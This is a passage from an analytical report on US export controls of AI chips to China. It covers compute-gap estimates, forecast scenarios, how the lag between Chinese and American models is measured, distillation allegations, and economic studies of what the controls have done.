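The figures in the table come from different methods, which alone could explain why the American lead appears to rise from 5 to 13 within a year and then fall to between 7 and 9.

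Data for the early years are also missing. Epoch AI's sales figures begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, including Huawei. The main smuggling estimates start in 2024, and nobody has a comparable figure for rented chips in 2022.

A rough calculation for legal purchases alone shows how large the error would be. World AI computing power reached about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Assuming it had grown 3.3-fold a year since the end of 2022, it was about 560,000 then. The A100s and similar AMD chips that China had legally bought by that date came to about 63,000 H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of the world total. Three years later, legal imports and Huawei chips made up just over 5 percent.

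China's share of the chips that are easiest to count may therefore have halved, and Epoch AI also finds that it has fallen over time. The calculation supports a decline but doesn't establish how steep it was. The uncertainty in the growth rate alone allows a share of 6 to 22 percent in 2022, and the calculation leaves out older chips and any that China made itself.

The totals for 2025 and 2026 are slightly more comparable, because ChinaTalk and IFP include the same kinds of supply. ChinaTalk's total for China, 2.8 million, was about 14 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide. Nvidia's expected sales for 2026, Huawei's output and one quarter's deliveries from Broadcom would raise the world total to at least 46 million by the end of 2026. IFP's total for China, 4.6 million, would be at most 10 percent of that.

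On these figures, the rest of the world's compute rose from six times China's to at least nine times within about a year, while China's own total grew by almost two thirds. But ChinaTalk and IFP estimated rented chips separately, and both put them at about a million, even though the estimates are months apart. At the low end of ChinaTalk's range, the rest of the world already had ten times as much compute as China at the start of that period. The gap probably widened in 2026, but these totals don't show whether that was because of the controls or because American companies spent so much more.

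### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, appeared on December 2, 2026, two weeks after the remote-access rule took effect. It compares compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese firms, including rented chips. Because the US figure depends on where the chips are and the Chinese figure on who uses them, Rhodium Group's starting ratio of 6 to 1 doesn't contradict Pilz and Khan's 8.1 to 1.

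Both scenarios assume that the United States closes off smuggling and unregulated renting of chips. In the strict scenario, it also enforces its rules on remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. In the transactional one, it lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud companies.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
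|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap from 6-fold to 12-fold within a year, but the gap also rises to 7-fold under the transactional scenario, so the policy's effect is better measured by comparing 7 with 12. If American compute were the same in both scenarios, strict enforcement would leave China with 58 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had in 2027. Applied to IFP's earlier projection of 8.8 million H100-equivalents, that is about 5.1 million, slightly more than at the end of 2026, so China's total could still grow a little while the American lead doubled.

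By 2030, the ratio depends more on how many chips Chinese factories make. Under strict enforcement, China would have few other sources, so the ratio could be 17 to 1 or 5 to 1 depending on its production. Over the next two years, production seems more likely to grow slowly. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could remain around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. It expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 but Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's.

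The strict policy gives the United States a larger lead in 2030 whether Chinese production grows quickly or slowly. That advantage could disappear if the policy itself caused China to build faster, because strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth ends at 5 to 1, the same ratio as the transactional policy with slow growth. The case for strict controls over that period therefore depends on whether shortages of memory and machines would hold back China's expansion or the lack of American chips would drive it. Rhodium Group considers a muddled middle course more likely than either scenario.

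### How soon a new rule would show

Rented chips can drop out of a count by user as soon as a contract ends. If Chinese companies lost every rented chip when the grace period runs out on February 17, 2027, IFP's total for China would fall from 4.6 million to about 3.5 million, and Pilz and Khan's ratio by user would rise from 8.1 to 1 to more than 10 to 1. Their ratio by location would stay at 11 to 1, because the chips themselves would not move.

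The actual change in February should be smaller, because Chinese companies can still rent below the limit or from licensed data centers, and recommendation systems for shopping and social media are reportedly exempt under certain conditions. Most of the effect would come later in 2027, when Chinese companies can't rent chips they otherwise would have. Before the rule, IFP expected rented compute to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, so the lost growth would be 1.8 million, almost twice the present amount.

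Some of that growth was already in doubt in November. The day after the rule took effect, DAMAC, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied Nvidia computing power to Alibaba, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. Enforcement will take longer to build up. The United States plans to increase the number of its export control officers abroad from eight in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and to 65 a year later if Congress approves the money.

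If enforcement is as strict as Rhodium's scenario assumes, the change in compute should therefore be large by the end of 2027, but it may be hard to detect in the estimates. Pilz and Khan's interval for the top five developers runs from 6 to 18, so one group of researchers could estimate 6 and another could later estimate 12 even if the gap had not changed. Repeating one method every few months would work better, because many of its errors would stay the same and largely cancel out. Cloud companies could settle much of the question for rented chips by reporting how much capacity they sell to Chinese customers.

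## What the gap between Chinese and American models shows

By most broad measures, the best Chinese AI models of 2026 have been four to eight months behind the best American ones, although American developers have had several times as much computing power. Critics of the export controls take the short lag as a sign that chips matter less than Washington thinks. Supporters answer that Chinese companies copy American models, or that Chinese models do better on tests than in actual use. Both arguments depend on how researchers measure the gap, and different measures give widely different results.

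### Months, points and percentages

To measure the gap in months, researchers find the first American model that was as capable as a given Chinese one and count the time since its release. This requires a single score for each model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models in Epoch AI's data scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, so China was about eight months behind.

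The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, borrows its method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, using the formula

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means about ten times the odds of solving a given task.

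Other comparisons are made by subtracting one model's score from another's. The score may be the percentage of tasks a model solves, or a rating based on people's preferences. On the website Arena, for example, users vote for the better of two answers from two anonymous models.

When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro that spring, the size of its deficit to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depended almost entirely on the test:

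| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, not public | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

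GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro are level in competition mathematics and 39 points apart in hacking. The six-point gap on GPQA understates the difference between them, since V4 Pro gave two and a half times as many wrong answers. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. With that lead, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

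CAISI put the lag at about eight months, while the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report suggested only two. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA. It also used some private tests, whose questions developers could not have trained their models on. However, outsiders cannot check those tests, and CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which has an interest in finding that China lags.

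The best-known figure makes the gap look very small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the two countries' top models had "closed almost completely". According to Business Today (2026), Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. Stanford calculated such percentages from Arena ratings in earlier editions. If it did so again, the percentage itself means very little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. On a rating near 1,500, it amounts to a lead of about 40 points, and a model with that lead wins about 56 percent of the votes against its rival.

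### The record since 2023

When the first controls took effect in October 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). The longest series since then uses the ECI. The table's index scores for 2023 to 2025 are approximate readings from a chart in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the US think tank SCSP. The October figures are from Bloomberg Intelligence, as cited in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking skills (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

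| Date | American lead | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 points | ECI |
| January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 | About 3 points | ECI |
| November 2025 | About 9 points | ECI |
| March 2026 | 2.7 percent | Stanford AI Index |
| May 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI's tests |
| July 2026, after Kimi K3 | 5 points | ECI |
| July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 | AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models |
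| October 2026 | About 3 percent, down from 15 early in the year and 9 in May | Bloomberg Intelligence |

These rows do not form one trend because the sources measure the gap differently. Early in 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 15 percent and Stanford at 2.7 percent. Anyone who compared Stanford's figure for March with Bloomberg's for May would wrongly conclude that the gap had tripled in two months.

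The best American score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the nine-point gap of November 2025 equalled almost eight months of American progress. This conversion is rough because progress comes in jumps. The longest lag Epoch AI has measured directly is 14 months, whereas the conversion would put the 26-point gap of 2023 at nearly two years. The measured lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a minimum of four.

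Epoch AI and Stanford even disagree about who has led. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American on Epoch AI's index, while Stanford reports that the United States and China have traded the lead several times since early 2025. Preference votes probably explain the difference, because a small change in style or tone can decide a close vote.

Epoch AI's average for the two countries covers data only up to December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, compared with three months in its October 2025 study. This gap is a reasonable stand-in for the Chinese lag, because the only two open-weight models that passed Counterpoint Research's (2026) informal threshold for frontier quality in July were Chinese. However, the gap leaves out closed Chinese models,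 so the true lag could be somewhat shorter.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the model's 2.8 trillion parameters within two weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best public American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a screen. K3's Arena rating for front-end coding was 1,679, against 1,631 for Fable 5. On the usual scale, that gap means K3 would get about 57 percent of the votes in a head-to-head comparison with Fable 5.

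K3 did less well in a broader comparison. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, reports a much larger gap in hacking. In one test, models tried to break into a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The best American models gained the ability to run any program in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The testers call these results preliminary, and they switched off the American models' safeguards, so the public versions would have been less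 willing to help.

Informed guesses put K3's overall lag at roughly three to six months. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had been six to nine months and had shrunk to perhaps three to five. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *On Kimi K3*) put it at four months or more, most likely six. On the ECI, K3 scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163, a difference of about four months at the recent pace of improvement. Headlines claiming an American lead of only weeks were based mainly on release dates and rankings.

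An estimate of the lag soon goes out of date. By mid-September, K3 had dropped to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News. The lag is shortest when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows until the next one. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, and Bloomberg Intelligence recorded the smallest gap it had measured so far.

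### The forecasts of November 2026

Two months later, coverage had turned pessimistic. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* described Chinese developers as under pressure from both the US government and American AI companies. The government was restricting their access to rented chips, and the companies were blocking distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag could reach nine months.

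The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but had not finished it. One person blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it lost all its computing power abroad.

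Moonshot's estimate shows that nine months is plausible. Suppose Moonshot always had China's best model and each new one came out four months behind American models. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from four months to ten before the next release and would average seven. With a release every twelve months, it would average ten. In practice the average would rise by less than three months, because several Chinese companies take turns having the best model and some depend less on rented chips.

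A nine-month lag would be roughly two to three times Lambert's figure of three to five months after K3, but only one month longer than CAISI's figure of eight months in May. The delay at Z.ai is also weak evidence about the remote-access rule, because the rule had only just taken effect.

### Copying and efficiency

A company with fewer chips can stay close partly because it does not have to discover everything itself. Much of the compute in AI research goes into experiments that fail, and once a competitor has shown that a method works, others can skip many of them. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained them, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. R1 scored 139 on the ECI, compared with 143 for o1, the full version of OpenAI's model.

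This fits the "fast following" that Chow describes, but one case isn't enough to establish how much compute a follower saves, and DeepSeek also did original research. Copying helps a company less as it nears the frontier, because there is less left to copy.

Newer models can perform better with less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about a fifth as many in 2025 and scored 19 points higher. GPT-5 scored five points above Kimi K2 Thinking but probably used about 16 times as much compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. If large amounts of extra compute add only a few points, a company short of chips loses less than the compute ratio suggests. These totals exclude experiments and any American compute used to generate answers for distillation.

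American labs have made such savings too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a small open-weight model from August 2025, took slightly more training compute than R1 and reached almost the same score. Good methods also spread in both directions between the two countries. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that American companies build products on Chinese open models.

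Low prices give some support to the efficiency explanation. CAISI's earlier evaluation found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. In its 2026 tests, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Z.ai claims that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times its size. But Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort in its tests, typically producing much more text than American models do in similar ones, so some of its quality comes from using more compute on each answer.

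### Distillation

To distill a model, a developer sends it a large number of tasks, records its answers and trains another model to reproduce them. For a hard problem, the answer can include a worked solution that the developer's own model might otherwise need hundreds of attempts to produce, each using time on the developer's chips. Distillation moves much of that work to the American company's chips, but the developer still needs its own to train the new model and serve its users.

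Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations of distillation. According to SCSP's summary, it attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies using some 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes 28.8 million of these to Alibaba, over six weeks in spring 2026 and through almost 25,000 accounts. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 a day per account, no more than a busy user might make, which helps explain why distillation is hard to stop. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI has accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

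These are allegations, and the accusers have something to gain. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited distillation when it called for tighter export controls in July. Beijing denies similar charges US agencies made in September. Even if every exchange took place, the counts don't measure how much the resulting models improved. Anthropic attributes only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than half a percent of the total, yet DeepSeek's models were among China's best. DeepSeek may have used other American models, gone undetected, or needed distillation less than its rivals. SCSP itself warns that the narrowing gap does not prove distillation was the cause.

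K3 is weaker at hacking than at other tasks, which The Decoder thinks fits the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, and American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a distilled model should be weakest at hacking. But K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had simply put less effort into hacking skills.

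The delay of GLM-5.5 is more direct evidence, because it followed the introduction of better safeguards against distillation. But the account comes from one anonymous source, who called the safeguards only part of the cause. If distillation is as important as the House committee believes, the safeguards should slow several Chinese companies during 2027, including those with enough chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could make the chip controls less effective. Blocking it would therefore leave Chinese companies more dependent on their own chips.

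### Saturated tests and unreleased models

The gap looks narrow partly because of the tests. When the best models solve nearly everything in a benchmark, it is saturated, and models that differ greatly in ability can get similar scores. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, for example, both scored 96 percent in competition mathematics. Stanford's own report warns that AI is improving faster than the tests used to measure it. Developers also choose which results to publish, and some tune their models to well-known tests.

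Saturation can explain why some comparisons show almost no gap, but not why the measured lag is months rather than years. CAISI's private tests and the ECI were designed to distinguish between strong models, and they also show a lag of well under a year. AISI found a somewhat longer lag on long hacking tasks than on short ones, so the gap could also be wider on other long tasks that most benchmarks don't cover.

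Public rankings also leave out models that companies have finished but not released. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* (2026), gives an example. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. By release dates, China was less than two months behind. But Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, so the comment estimates the true gap at about six months.

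That estimate assumes Moonshot released K2.6 within a few weeks of finishing it, which outsiders can't confirm. Chinese companies may hold back models too. Unreleased models still matter for the comparison because a company can use them to write code and run experiments for its next model long before rivals can test or distill them.

### If chips matter less than expected

These explanations can also sound like excuses, because the controls are four years old and American developers have roughly ten times the compute of their Chinese counterparts, yet Chinese models keep arriving only a few months after American ones. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report on K3 "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

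A rough calculation supports the critics. The world's stock of AI compute has grown 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year, so a country with a tenth of its rival's compute has about as much as the rival had two to two and a half years earlier. If compute alone determined the quality of models, Chinese models would lag by about that long. Parrack's smaller estimate of a 3.5-fold gap between individual labs would still put them 13 to 16 months behind, but the measured lag is four to eight months. Knowledge, talent, data and copying must make up the difference, and a ban on chip sales does little to restrict any of them.

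The calculation is too simple in one respect, since a Chinese company can use today's methods with its smaller stock of chips. But that is largely the critics' point. As long as methods spread within months, a shortage of chips sets a country back at the frontier much less than the compute ratio suggests.

There are two reasons not to conclude that chips hardly matter. The first is that a month of lag now represents more progress than it used to. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Seven months now bring roughly as much improvement as 13 months did before, so Chinese models could stay seven months behind while falling further behind in ability.

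The second is that on the ECI, Chinese models have repeatedly come close to the lead but never taken it. If compute made little difference and China's researchers were as good as America's, a Chinese model should have led at least briefly in three years. A country that relies on following others would catch up quickly and then stay just behind, as China has. America's head start, larger budgets and unrestricted choice of chips could all have contributed.

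tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest a way to tell these cases apart. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage, and ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress is mostly homegrown, Chinese companies would overtake. If it depends on following, they would slow down too. No American slowdown has yet put this to the test.

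For some purposes it makes little difference which account is right. BIS justified the 2023 rule by citing the use of frontier models in advanced warfare. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their models, so a Chinese military unit with a few servers can run one that is only months behind the best American models. On this point the critics have a strong case, because the controls have not kept models this capable out of China.

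## Separating the effect of the controls from other causes

The effect of the export controls is the difference between the compute and AI models China has and those it would have had if the US had never restricted sales. Economists call that alternative the counterfactual, and they can only estimate it. Pilz and Khan estimate that Chinese users have about an eighth as much AI compute as American users at the end of 2026, but this ratio doesn't measure the effect of the controls because it compares China with the US rather than with the counterfactual.

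AI Frontiers argues that if SMIC had received its EUV machine in 2019, it would probably have bought many more, Beijing would have added public money, and SMIC would have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. SMIC would almost certainly have received the machine without the controls, because it had already ordered it. It is much less certain that SMIC would have become the second-largest producer, because Intel and Samsung both have EUV machines and still trail TSMC.

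Anecdotes are an even weaker guide to what would have happened without controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against using them this way, citing solar panels and electric cars, two industries in which Chinese companies rose without comparable American controls to spur them on. So a Chinese advance in chips is poor evidence that the controls caused it.

### Why simple comparisons fail

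The effect of the controls can't be estimated in the standard way, by comparing China with a similar country that they did not affect. The United States is the only other country with an AI industry on the scale of China's, and the controls affect it too, since they can leave more chips for American buyers. Comparing Chinese companies with one another is also difficult, because the chip rules covered all of them on the same day.

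Comparing Chinese AI before and after a rule is difficult because of the delay between buying chips and releasing models. If that delay is 12 to 30 months, a Chinese model released in June 2026 depends on chips ordered between December 2023 and June 2025. During that time Washington restricted memory, issued and abandoned the diffusion framework, and cut off the H20. Nobody can tell from the model which of these mattered. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the changes of January 2026 sent "mixed signals" about what Washington wanted. Companies that stockpile because they expect another change distort the comparison further.

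Secrecy is a subtler problem because the controls may cause it. Pilz and colleagues think Chinese owners had reason to hide their supercomputers from American scrutiny, especially if the machines contained smuggled chips. The number of Chinese systems added to their list fell in 2021 and 2022 and rose in 2024. If owners hide more chips after each new rule, China's known compute will fall even when its real compute does not, and the rule will look more effective than it was.

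### American spending as a rival explanation

The United States might have pulled ahead even without controls, because its companies spent more. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2022 at $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China. For 2024 the figures were $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion, so American investment went from about 3.5 times China's to almost 12 times in two years.

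Most of that change came from rising American investment. If Chinese investment had stayed at $13.4 billion, the ratio would still have reached about 8 to 1. American investors were responding to ChatGPT and its successors, and would probably have done so whatever BIS had decided.

These figures measure investment in private companies. They leave out much of China's state funding and what large companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own revenue, which pays for most AI chips. They are also a poor guide to spending on chips. If China spent a twelfth as much on chips as the United States, an eightfold compute gap would mean that Chinese buyers got more computing power for their money. They almost certainly get less, because smuggled chips sell at a markup and data centers such as Huawei's at Horinger cost a lot.

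If a dollar instead buys half as much compute in China, an eightfold compute gap would consist of a fourfold gap in spending and a twofold gap in compute per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, spending would account for two thirds of the gap. The controls would account for much of the remaining third, though Beijing's import limits and the weakness of Chinese chips also raise costs.

But two thirds is not a safe estimate of what would have happened anyway, because Chinese companies may spend less when they cannot get good chips. In November 2026, for example, Alibaba warned that it might scale back its data centers. AI Frontiers quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the chip bans. An analysis that holds spending constant would count this lost investment as a separate cause, and so underestimate the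 controls' effect.

In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, the researcher Kyle Chan said that limited access to capital, as well as to compute, constrains Chinese AI. He also noted that Beijing cares more than Washington about efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines, so some of the difference in spending is a choice. The controls may also have increased some Chinese chip purchases. AI Frontiers suggests that they persuaded China's leaders that data centers mattered, and that state-owned firms then bought chips they could not use well, though it calls the evidence for this weak.

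Without company accounts that separate spending on AI chips from other spending, nobody can say how much of the fourfold compute gap in this example the controls caused. Differences in spending are still the strongest alternative explanation, and the size of the gap alone cannot rule them out.

### What happened to listed Chinese companies

Economists have had more success isolating the effect of a narrower policy, the Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive most American technology. BIS has added Chinese companies to the list at different times, so researchers can compare them with similar companies that were not on it.

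The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a listed company's sales grow from 100 to 110 while those of similar unlisted companies grow from 100 to 150. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the listing did no harm. Difference-in-differences assumes that the listed company's sales would also have reached 150 without the listing, so the estimated effect is minus 40. An event study repeats the calculation for each year before and after the listing. If the two groups' sales were already diverging before the listing, the comparison is suspect.

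*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) applied the method to company accounts. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, applied it to patents. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 rule that restricted goods with possible uses for China's military. BIS had dropped 18 types of product from the draft of that rule and kept 59, so the paper could compare companies that had imported products from one group with companies that had imported products only from the other.

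| Study | Companies affected | Period | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 on the Entity List | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58 percent, jobs 33 percent, total assets 36 percent |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 on the Entity List | 2006–2021 | Patent applications down 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent adjusted for quality |
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of the restricted goods | 2001–2013 | Research spending up 49.1 percent, patent applications up 41.3 percent |

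The loss of revenue grows from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five, which is good evidence that export restrictions can take years to have their full effect. But the five-year figure comes only from companies that BIS listed before 2020, and the whole sample covers about an eighth of the Chinese companies on the list. Albertson and colleagues also had to leave out any company that stopped reporting its accounts soon after its listing, whether or not it had failed.

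Listed companies can also lose business without China losing it. Albertson and colleagues suggest that customers may have moved to unlisted suppliers. If those suppliers were Chinese, the business stayed in China. The comparison would then also exaggerate the effect, because the unlisted companies would have gained from the same event that hurt the listed ones.

The two patent studies reach opposite results, but they may both be right. In the World Bank study, the decline in patenting came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. The 2007 rule mainly reduced access to goods. The value of restricted goods that the affected companies imported from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, which gave them and their Chinese suppliers a reason to develop replacements. The suppliers' related patent applications more than quadrupled.

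Even this explanation doesn't settle the matter, since Albertson and colleagues cite several other studies in which companies did more research and patented more after BIS listed them. A company can also file many patents on memory chips and still be unable to make the chips in volume. The goods restricted in 2007 may have been easier to replace than an EUV machine or a stack of high-bandwidth memory.

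*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) applies the same method to patents, grouped by field of technology. American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields relative to other fields, while applications by Chinese companies at home did not change significantly. American companies were bringing less of their technology to China, but the study found no matching fall in Chinese invention.

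### Trade and American suppliers

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's research service, is the study that most directly examines the chip rules themselves. It tracks monthly exports of 32 types of chips, machines and materials from 2017 to August 2024, and estimates that the controls cut American chip exports to China by 21 percent. Over the same period, other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2 percent, or about $11 billion a year, and the increase was visible after about eight months.

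The 21 percent figure is weak evidence about AI, because trade statistics group advanced chips with ordinary ones and Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan. The equipment result is more useful, because it is consistent with China's rush to buy from Japan and the Netherlands before they matched the American rules. The controls may therefore have temporarily increased China's equipment purchases, which is the opposite of their purpose.

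*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers appeared on BIS lists between 2010 and 2022. The suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent more than expected, an average loss of $857 million in market value and about $130 billion in total. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and found no replacements elsewhere within three years. The Chinese companies were more successful at finding new partners, and turned to Chinese suppliers and to foreign ones not subject to American rules.

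CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports a more positive result for 30 American and allied chip companies. The companies affected by the October 2022 rules raised their research spending by 68 percent over the next two years, compared with 27 percent for the others. But the affected companies sold AI chips and the machines to make them, and demand for AI rose sharply during the same period. CSIS gives this as a likely explanation. The study makes it hard to argue that the controls left these companies short of research money, but it includes no Chinese companies, so it cannot show whether the controls slowed China.

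### Open models and research on efficiency

Only one of these studies looks at something close to AI models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied projects related to language models. Around major American policy events, Chinese copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week and American copying by 0.012. The Chinese increase is about twelve times as large, but it is only about one extra copy per project every seven weeks.

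Chinese researchers also worked more on methods that save compute after the 2022 controls, such as compressing models and running them on small devices. A shortage of chips could explain this shift, but so could a shortage of money or China's existing desire for cheap AI in its factories and phones. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association and don't claim that the controls caused the shift. More copying of open code also doesn't show whether the resulting models are better or worse than they would have been without the controls.

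So none of these studies estimates how much compute China lost or how many months its models fell behind because of the controls. The remote-access rule of November 2026 may make these effects easier to estimate. It will affect companies that rent a lot of computing power abroad much more than those that own their chips, so researchers could compare the two groups through 2027 and 2028. The comparison would still be imperfect, because companies that lose rented chips will bid up chip prices inside China, which hurts the other group too.

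### Is it always too early to tell?

Supporters of the controls often answer bad news by saying that the effect will come later. The delay between a ban and its effect makes this answer reasonable for a while, but supporters could keep giving it indefinitely. In April 2025, the researcher Lennart Heim predicted for RAND that the controls would "bite harder" but gave no date, so no outcome can contradict the prediction. Critics' claims can also be hard to test. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese AI, but gives no estimate of how fast it would have advanced without them.

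It is fairer to score only predictions with a date or a number. Heim made some of those too. Critics made fewer, but Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued for selling the H200 on the grounds that AI progress had leveled off. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) supported tighter controls but predicted strong Chinese production without them. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* cites IFP's forecast of Chinese production, and IFP also supports the controls.

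| Prediction | What happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Heim, April 2025: China will likely match American models in 2025 | About eight months behind on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2025, but almost level in Stanford's comparison | Mostly wrong |
| Heim, April 2025: the United States keeps a compute lead of roughly ten to one | 8 or 10 to 1, depending on what is counted | Right |
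| US Commerce Department, 2025: Huawei will make 200,000 AI chips that year | About 800,000 | Wrong |
| IFP: China can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper chips a year | 880,000 expected in 2026 from Huawei alone | Too low |
| Brookings, February 2026: AI progress has leveled off | The best American score on Epoch AI's index rose about nine points in eight months, close to its usual pace | Wrong |
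| AEI, June 2026: China's machines can print millions of high-end dies in 2026 | Huawei on course for 1.5 million chips, some with two dies each | Probably right |

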